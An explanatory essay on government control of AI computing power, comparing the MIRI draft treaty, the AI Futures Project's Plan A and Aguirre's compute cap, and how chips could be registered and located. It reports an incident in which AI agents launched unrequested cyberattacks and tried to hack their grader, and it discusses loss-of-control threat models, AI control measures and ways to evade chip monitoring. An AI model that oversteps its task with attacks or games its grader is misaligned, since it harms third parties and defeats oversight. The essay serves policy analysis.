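# Government control of computing power to prevent AI catastrophe: what it would require and what its precedents show

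## Why do people want to control computing to prevent AI catastrophe?

"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Compute governance means using rules about compute to influence who develops AI, how fast, and for what. Governments already practise mild forms of it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the largest models. Some people who think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity want governments to go much further by tracking every specialised AI chip, deciding who may train or run large models, and inspecting the data centres that house the chips.

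### How developers build a large model

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, and training is the process of setting them. The developer starts with essentially random weights, has the model predict something, such as the next word in a passage from the internet, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After trillions of such predictions, the model can write code or hold a conversation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to this process: the data, the algorithms that determine how the model learns from it, and the compute that carries out the arithmetic. Skilled people have to combine the three.

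The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data, so a model with a trillion weights that learns from 17 trillion fragments takes about 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025). The order also covered any cluster of chips able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, which real runs never reach, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the computing power used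 to train leading systems grew 350 million-fold over thirteen years.

Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per answer than training does. The same trillion-weight model needs roughly two operations per weight for each fragment it writes, so an answer of 500 fragments takes about 10^15 FLOP. The compute used in the training run could produce a hundred billion such answers. Popular services do produce answers on that scale, and most AI compute goes to inference. But a single copy runs on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it, so anyone who obtains the weights can use the model with far fewer resources than the original developer had. This is a large part of why would-be regulators care about training, the stage at which a developer can least easily avoid using a lot of hardware in one place.

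### Why chips look like the easiest input to govern

Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or talent because they are physical objects. An inspector can count them and look up how many operations per second each one performs. When one company is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that capacity, and whoever has physical possession can cut off a user by disconnecting the machine. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone has published them, others can copy them with almost no effort, and taking down the original achieves little. Talent is hard to measure, and free societies limit how far a state may direct where people work or what they study.

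The chips are also expensive, and training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of them. A 2023 article in Asterisk gave a price of $10,000 to $40,000 for each of the Nvidia chips then in common use. At those prices, 20,000 chips would have cost $200 million to $800 million, excluding the building and electricity. Facilities on this scale are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023.

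Then there is the supply chain, in which a few firms hold the key steps. The market shares below date from 2020 to 2025.

| Step | What happens | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers lay out the processor | Nvidia (US), with over 90% of data-centre graphics processors; Google designs its own AI chips |
| Lithography machines | Extreme ultraviolet light prints the finest circuit patterns | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
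| Fabrication | Factories turn silicon wafers into chips | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% of the most advanced AI chips |
| Cloud computing | Operators house the chips and rent them out | Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate outside China |
| Model development | Developers train and run models | Tens of organisations at the frontier |

A newcomer can't quickly replace any of the first three. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In principle, a government could learn where nearly all new AI chips go by dealing with a handful of companies in three countries. That could change. By 2023 the Chinese company Huawei was selling phones with a fairly advanced chip made in China, and some engineers think that older lithography methods could produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently.

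The more basic weakness is that algorithms improve. Each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed FLOP threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover. How much this matters depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from whichever model is the most capable in the world, and more compute keeps producing more capable models, then the danger stays with a few very large projects and chip controls keep working. Heim and colleagues make roughly this argument. If instead the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, more people can reach that level each year, and the controls have to cover ever smaller amounts of hardware.

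### What the controls are supposed to prevent

People use "AI catastrophe" to mean several different things. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, names four: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of a bad order such as a stable global dictatorship. War depends mostly on how states react to one another. The other three call for quite different domestic rules.

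Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or break into a power grid. The harm happens when the model is run, which may need little hardware. The natural remedies are safeguards on finished models, limits on who gets access, and good security for the weights, since a thief can remove the developer's safeguards. Chip controls help less, especially against small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took under 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. A compute threshold low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

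Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. A rule that applies only at public release may come too late, because the developer runs the model internally first. Sastry and colleagues note that the risk could be even greater inside the company, where a model may have easier access to private code and to its own weights. People who take this threat seriously therefore have a reason to want rules on training and internal use, and controlling compute is the most practical way to regulate both.

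Concentration of power is the awkward one. Here the fear is that a company or a government uses AI to dominate everyone else, and the remedies are courts, divided authority and wide access to the technology. Strict compute control pushes the other way, since it gives some official the power to decide who may build AI at all. MIRI's team rated four possible futures for the level of each risk, and the conflict is visible in the ratings:

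| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an "off switch", then halt frontier AI together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races ahead with a national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments leave companies mostly alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

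These ratings are the team's own judgements, and the team favours the halt, in the first row. Someone who expected an authoritarian state to cheat on a halt would probably rate it worse. But even the team gives the halt only a middling mark on lock-in, and the centralisation that lowers the national project's misuse score also worsens its lock-in score.

### How the subject reached legislatures in 2026

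For years, think tanks and university groups did most of the work on these ideas. Legislators took them up in earnest in 2026, after AI had become much more capable. By the middle of that year, AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Four years earlier, models could barely write a coherent line of code, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers. In September, Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors.

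*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also gave a second reason for alarm. In what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had told them to attack. They also tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.) Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. This is a forecast from a competitor of OpenAI, although Amodei also reports milder incidents at Anthropic.

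Politicians reacted quickly. In July, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, treated this as a possible turning point. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at virtually all mental tasks (the bill's definition is somewhat broader).

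In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill to regulate AI had enough support to advance. President Trump called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

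### A ladder of measures

The proposals now in circulation run from paperwork to the use of force. In rough order of how much they demand:

1. Reporting. Developers tell the government about large training runs and large clusters, as Biden's order required. They don't have to wait for an answer.
2. Safety testing. Someone checks the model for dangerous abilities. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do.
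3. Licensing of release. A developer may train a model freely but needs approval before offering it to anyone. The Sanders–Casar bill includes a rule of this kind for advanced systems, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.
4. Licensing of training. The developer needs permission before the run begins. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes one way to enforce this: cloud companies would refuse large amounts of compute to any developer who had not registered.
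5. Registration of chips. A public body records the serial number and owner of every AI chip and updates the entry whenever the chip changes hands, breaks or goes out of use.
6. Monitored data centres. Inspectors, or devices built into the hardware, check what the chips are actually computing and whether it matches what the operator declared.
7. A ban with enforcement abroad. States forbid training above some limit everywhere, and act against countries that refuse or cheat. MIRI's proposed halt belongs here.

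This order is approximate. A government could register chips without licensing anyone, or pass a ban without inspecting any buildings. Not everyone who calls for slowing down wants the strictest measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

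"Total control" here means that nobody may own, train on or run large amounts of compute without the state's knowledge and permission. The first three rungs clearly fall short of this. A training licence covers only training, and only developers who apply. With a chip registry, the state knows who owns the hardware, but the owner can still use it for anything. Total control therefore begins at the sixth rung, where the state combines registration and licensing with monitoring of what the machines are doing, and can refuse a use before it starts. The seventh rung extends that power across borders.

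The scope of this definition depends on what counts as "large". Heim and colleagues would exempt small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. With a high threshold, even the sixth rung would cover only big data centres, not laptops or games consoles. But if better algorithms let developers do dangerous things with fewer chips, the state has to lower the threshold or accept that some dangerous work will continue below it.

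## What would a complete regime contain?

Two groups have described a regime of this kind in enough detail for outsiders to check the numbers. The technical governance team at MIRI wrote a draft treaty under which the world stops making AI more capable until researchers know how to do it safely. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, wrote a plan under which the United States and China keep making AI more capable, but slowly and in full view of each other. Both groups would first move nearly all AI chips into data centres that the two governments can inspect. They disagree about what the chips may then be used for, and about whether scientists should publish AI research or stop doing it.

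### Who runs the MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a proposed treaty article by article. It defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could apply that test in time, the parties would presume that anyone who trains a model without permission and above the numerical limits is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's actual intent.

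The United States and China govern the agreement through an Executive Council, and at first they are its only members. A technical body under the council keeps the registers, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the limits. The council acts by consensus, so either country can block a change, including one that tightens a limit. The head of the technical body can tighten a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Deadlock would do more damage here than in a warship treaty, because a fixed compute threshold gets looser every year.

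MIRI's side has also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has a quite different governing structure. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft's council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority vote. Scher and colleagues prefer the smaller council because a smaller group can change the rules faster, and because they expect the two leading AI powers to have an outsized say anyway.

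Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing does not accept it as a state. The team suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The limits on training

Both MIRI texts use the same thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval, no monitoring |
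| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

A developer who wants to train in the middle band must show the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and each must approve the run in writing. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the half-trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The version published with the book is more lenient. If the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, the developer may go ahead, although the agency can extend that deadline indefinitely.

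By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were already public. Governments can't undo those releases or stop people from running the models, but the lower ceiling for older models may stop people from improving them much.

The technical body can also grant exemptions, even above the ban's threshold, for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Anyone may keep running existing AI, so the agreement acts as a freeze, and most users of today's chatbots would notice little at first.

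### The limit on chips

Scher and colleagues back up the training limits with a limit on unmonitored hardware, because inspectors can count chips but can't directly observe the computation they perform. Their unit is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared facility under monitoring. Chips belong to the same set if they share a site, have a fast enough connection, or work together on one job, so three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in one building.

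Once the agreement takes effect, each country has 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers. It must update the register every 90 days. Anyone moving chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. Inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they can't monitor must stop making chips.

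Private owners keep their property. The owner of a large data centre leaves it where it is and admits inspectors. The owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, which the team thinks is a modest burden because cloud customers already work that way.

Both treaty texts set the threshold at 16 H100s, but the book is stricter. According to a note in the accompanying draft, 16 is twice the number the book mentions as clearly safe, so the book's figure is eight. Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to drop to eight, but they started at 16 because smaller clusters are harder to find.

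### What a few chips can do

The choice between eight and sixteen is easier to judge with some arithmetic. At 40% of their theoretical speed, eight H100s perform

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second.

At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about ten years. With sixteen chips, both runs take half as long. Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favorable to a cheat, namely 50% utilization and lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

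| Size of run | 8 chips, 40% use | 16 chips, 40% use | 16 chips, shorter numbers, 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 36 days | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1 year | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |

So the chip limit does very little to enforce the lower threshold. As the team concedes, the owner of an undeclared cluster can cross it in days or weeks. The limit is meant to protect the upper threshold, and it does that reasonably well. Crossing that threshold would require using half a million dollars' worth of hardware on one secret job for two years, which the team calls only "somewhat impractical". Halving the permitted number of chips would increase the time to four years.

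The 10^23 FLOP ceiling on further training looks weaker. On the team's assumptions, an undeclared cluster would reach it in about ten weeks, and could start from one of the best open-weight models already in circulation. An owner could also split a job across several clusters. Twenty separate sets of sixteen chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks if they could be linked over ordinary connections without losing speed. The treaty forbids this, since it counts chips that work together as one cluster, but the protection would then depend on someone detecting the violation rather than on the hardware being too slow.

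### How the lines compare with real models

The thresholds are deliberately low by industry standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. All three were near the frontier in 2025, and MIRI's ban would make it illegal to train any of them again. The threshold in President Biden's reporting order, 10^26 FLOP, was a hundred times the threshold for MIRI's ban. The protein model AlphaFold 2, which took under 10^23 FLOP, would have been legal, though it might have needed approval.

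Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it. They limit computation, measured in FLOP, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows at what scale the danger begins either, so they chose a limit that they think is safe with 2025 algorithms, with some margin for better ones.

### Why MIRI would also forbid research

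Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. Their upper and lower thresholds are a factor of a hundred apart, so progress at that rate would cover the gap in a little over four years. Anyone could then train the equivalent of a model that the regime would prohibit today, without oversight, on sixteen chips in about a week.

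Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. The team thinks this may be impossible, and would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also jump ahead of its average rate. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A wholly different approach to AI might not need many specialised chips.

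They conclude that states would also have to prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or helps people defeat the inspections. Research on narrow applications could continue. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The list of approved techniques would help too, because if an inspector found an unfamiliar algorithm in a medium-sized training run, somebody would probably have been doing forbidden research.

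Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see this one as regrettable but necessary. I don't think anyone has found a clean way to separate restricted research from permitted research. A better training method for self-driving cars may also be a better training method for language models. The treaty's definition of AI has a similar problem, and its drafters admit it might be broad enough to cover a spellchecker.

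### Starting and stopping

The team proposes that governments begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement, because it doesn't expect them to sign all this at once. Chip consolidation could also happen in stages. Sites with more than 100,000 H100s might have ten days to comply, and those with more than 10,000 another thirty. But a gradual schedule gives a dishonest government more time to hide things.

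The halt has no fixed end date and could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include an alignment research field with years of success at making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under international monitoring.

One part of the design may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control inference as well as training, which would take much more intrusive rules. They apply the same reasoning to AI that can substantially automate AI development. If the models that now write most of the code at the major AI companies qualify, then by the team's own argument a freeze that lets everyone keep running existing AI is no longer enough.

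### Plan A: keep going, under supervision

The other detailed design, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), is a year-by-year story of how the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July, they called it a recommendation and not a prediction. The plan it describes is called Plan A, to distinguish it from less attractive alternatives and from Plan S, a full shutdown.

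The mechanisms resemble MIRI's. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, the two governments order chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check compliance. The governments also trace the chips already in use and move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country can inspect the other's operations. Devices in these buildings show both governments what the chips are doing. The devices don't exist yet, but the project thinks one to two years of work would be enough to get them ready.

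The plans diverge from there. Under Plan A, the two countries set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same rate. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train the models and sell access to them. The countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. Rodriguez and Cox note that even then the economy is growing so fast that governments use a cap-and-trade system for compute to limit it to one doubling a year. Millions or billions of these expert-level AIs work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are trustworthy, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while humans still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes after this handover.

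The planners don't propose simply stopping, as MIRI would, mainly because they doubt that a deal would hold. If it collapses after decades of standing still, the race resumes with little gained from the delay. Meanwhile, a cheat with hidden chips has more time to catch up, and better hardware and algorithms make dangerous AI possible on smaller machines. Astral Codex Ten adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, that AI might help prevent. These arguments favour using the time while the deal lasts, but they don't show that the work can be done safely. The AI Futures Project itself says that Plan S is a serious proposal and might even be better.

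The deeper disagreement is about whether people can safely use expert-level AI that they don't fully trust. Plan A relies on data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, guards who search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries that watch for suspicious behaviour. Scher and colleagues call the general strategy of getting early human-level AI to solve alignment "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that weaker AIs may be unable to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may be neither aligned nor controllable. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubted that so many years of rapid progress could pass without producing superintelligence. One of the planners replied that all legal AI research would be closely regulated and in public view, and that a covert project would struggle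 to use the best AIs without being detected. The reader answered that with a million digital geniuses at work, people will lose control however good the regulations are. The planner's points address people who break the rules, but do little to address the worry about losing control of the AIs.

A moving ceiling also faces the measurement problem that led MIRI to use FLOP. If nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, regulators will sometimes learn only after training that a model is above the ceiling. Small steps would limit the overshoot but would not rule out a surprise.

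### Publish everything or forbid it

The two plans take nearly opposite approaches to research. Plan A makes all AI research public. This lets governments and outside scientists see what is being built and helps dozens of companies reach the frontier, so that no single company or country can dominate. But a covert project can read the papers too.

The planners try to reduce that drawback by having governments ban particular techniques. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators are alarmed, and the President and Xi Jinping argue until they agree on a ban, but by then the results are already public.

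In the discussion under the project's announcement, one critic argued that a plan like this would not prevent the discovery of an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. The critic wanted to confine AI research to people with security clearances and make it a crime for them to share what they knew. Another participant pointed out that officials from both countries would then know the algorithm, and each government could secretly run it. Neither secrecy nor openness works well once such an algorithm exists, so the best hope is to delay its discovery.

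How much that requires a ban on research depends on how much progress in algorithms depends on large computers. Another participant estimated that roughly 90% of it does. If that is right, controlling data centres already slows most research, and MIRI's ban adds less than it seems to. If a small group can make the decisive discovery with pen and paper, Plan A has a serious gap, and even MIRI's regime might miss the discovery. In the same discussion, one participant proposed a compromise in which governments severely restrict the supply of compute and leave researchers mostly alone, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years.

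### Disagreements, open weights and private use

MIRI's draft gives every dispute a default outcome. If the two inspectors disagree about a training run, the run doesn't happen, and if the two governments disagree about a threshold, the threshold doesn't change. Plan A has no comparable procedure. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the planners describe in detail how each country could destroy the other's compute but barely explain how the two would settle a dispute before reaching that point. One of the planners answered that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and still thought that openness plus case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a government would want to know how disputes would be settled before it signed.

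The plan deliberately includes a threat of destruction, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side can disable the other's data centres but expects to lose its own in return. MIRI's treaty also provides for force, but as a last resort after diplomacy and sanctions.

Plan A also ends the release of new advanced open-weight models, since a model that anyone can download can run outside the monitored sites. It allows some private use within those sites. Up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers without recording what they typed, and up to 100 million could do so with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee of privacy. Computing with no such guarantee is capped at 100 billion H100-equivalents, a million times the fully private allowance. The critic is alarmed by how much conversation this would leave readable. The planner who replied said that the plan would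 still work tolerably without the open-weight ban and with much more private use, so these provisions, unlike the chip controls, seem negotiable.

### Aguirre's hard cap

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a simpler barrier. No one could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, or run one at more than 10^20 operations a second, until governments agreed internationally to lift the cap. The training limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so it would restrict far less of the industry. The limit on running speed, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full capacity, has no counterpart in the MIRI agreement. It is meant to guard against systems that could become dangerous by running very fast or in very many copies.

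A cap this high is easier to police because only very large facilities could break it, but better algorithms would also make it inadequate sooner. If algorithms continue to improve threefold a year, after three years a run of 10^27 FLOP would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute now. Aguirre would also regulate powerful systems below the cap, but without a ban on research, the cap would have to keep falling to keep capabilities from rising.

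The table sets the three designs side by side.

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A | Aguirre's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Running existing models; training up to 10^22 FLOP; undeclared clusters of up to 16 H100s; research on narrow applications | Commercial AI below the current ceiling; publication of all AI research; rapid growth of compute at monitored sites | Most AI below both caps |
| Licenses | Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP; transfers of chips; chip production; exemptions for safe uses | Chip buyers and data centres; more capable models as the two countries raise the ceiling | Powerful general systems below the caps |
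| Forbids | Training above 10^24 FLOP; further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP; larger clusters outside declared sites; research towards superintelligence | Models above the current ceiling; new advanced open-weight models; secret AI research; techniques that governments agree are unsafe | Training above 10^27 FLOP; running a system above 10^20 operations a second |

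## Could every AI chip be found and tracked?

All three designs depend on governments knowing where the chips are. Governments would have to register new chips as they leave the factory and find the millions that companies have already sold. Registration is easier because so few plants make the parts. Finding chips already in use gets harder as the clusters get smaller. A site with 100,000 chips is visible from space, but sixteen chips fit into two servers in a back office.

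### Registering new chips

Scher and colleagues propose to start monitoring before the chips are finished. Inspectors would watch the two or three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. They would also watch the factories that make the processors and the plants that package, test and assemble them. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Some of these plants also make phone chips, but inspectors could easily distinguish AI chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors would need Beijing's cooperation to monitor China's own chip plants.

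Chips become harder to track once they are on sale. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Avellar and Grunewald describe how Nvidia's products reach their users. Some customers buy directly. Others buy from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or from small resellers around the world, which get their stock from a few big distributors. Under current US law, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips. Export filings show what a company shipped, but not which chips are in a given building today. A useful registry would therefore need a new entry at every resale.

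It would also need checking, because anyone can print a false serial-number label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Small samples work surprisingly well. If an owner has secretly sold 10% of its chips, a random request for 30 of them will include at least one missing chip with probability

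1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

The owner would lose a few chips for a few days. Data centres already have routines for swapping chips out, since a small fraction fail every year.

### Finding the chips already sold

For older chips, Scher and colleagues would first require owners to declare any cluster above the 16-H100 limit. Investigators would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors, and look into any discrepancies. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips through ordinary channels at some point.

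Inspectors could find the biggest sites by their electricity use. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Larger sites need substations and transmission lines that are visible in satellite images. Inspectors might even visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. But sixteen chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in an office building.

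For smaller clusters, the team's proposal relies more on people. Police could interview the technicians who install servers and cooling equipment, pose as buyers on the black market, and watch the repair trade. Governments could pay owners to hand over their chips, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if they needed it, asylum for themselves and their families.

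The team rated each method for authorities searching their own country and for foreign verifiers checking on them. The table gives the smallest cluster, in H100s, for which the team considers a method very useful.

| Method | Domestic authorities | Foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | 16 | 16 |
| Sales records | 1,000 | 16 |
| Inspections | 100 | 100 |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 | 10,000 |
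| Electricity use | Some help with large sites | 10,000 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 | Some help |
| Watching the black market | 16 | 16 |
| Whistleblowers | Some help | 16 |

The ratings for foreign verifiers seem too high where the suspected government supplies the evidence. A government that hides a cluster will also leave it out of the reports, and may be able to falsify the sales records. To find a cluster of fewer than about 10,000 chips, a foreign power would have to rely mostly on spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. MIRI's draft would allow up to twenty inspections a year in each country, at 24 hours' notice. But each one needs the Executive Council's approval, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious, but other countries still wouldn't know what was in the building.

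The team expects to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Most chips are in large clusters, so the authorities would account for most of them quickly. The remaining clusters, down to sixteen chips, would take about two years, which is longer than the 120 days in the treaty's text.

How much the missing chips matter depends on what the regime is trying to prevent. The next table uses the team's assumptions about chip speed, along with the assumption that all the missing chips work together efficiently.

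| Missing H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | Time to 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's cap) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

Under Aguirre's cap, governments could lose track of several thousand chips without much immediate danger, but to enforce MIRI's ban they would have to find nearly every cluster of a hundred chips.

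### Locating a chip by signal delay

Once officials know that a chip exists, they can check on it remotely. GPS won't do, because the signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The usual proposal is to time a message instead. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back the answer. The landmark measures the round trip, and since the signal travels both ways,

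distance = speed × time / 2.

Internet signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains, which is roughly 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, then

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,000 km.

The chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the landmark, and probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and the routers and the chip itself add delay. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine the measurements into an estimate of the chip's location.

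Accuracy of 1,000 kilometres is enough in some places but not others. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, in the far south of China, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore would show that the chip isn't in China. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to show the same thing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document in favour of tracking, says tracking would be accurate to about 50 miles. That requires a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, which is possible only if the landmark is near the data centre.

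A worldwide network would still be cheap. Fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to write the chip software. The top figure is about the price of 400 H100s in 2025.

A fast answer proves that whatever holds the key is near the landmark, but a slow one proves little, since the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may be adding delay on purpose. The owner can't beat the speed of light, but if officials allow for the delays of an ordinary internet route, a smuggler with a fast private line could answer from farther away than they expect. Someone who took over a landmark could report false times. A chip in a crate can't answer, so the method would miss a theft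 in transit until the chip failed to appear at its destination.

The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security problem. A well-equipped laboratory might be able to extract the key with an ion beam or a laser microscope. The owner could then leave a decoy at the approved site to answer the landmark and move the real chip elsewhere.

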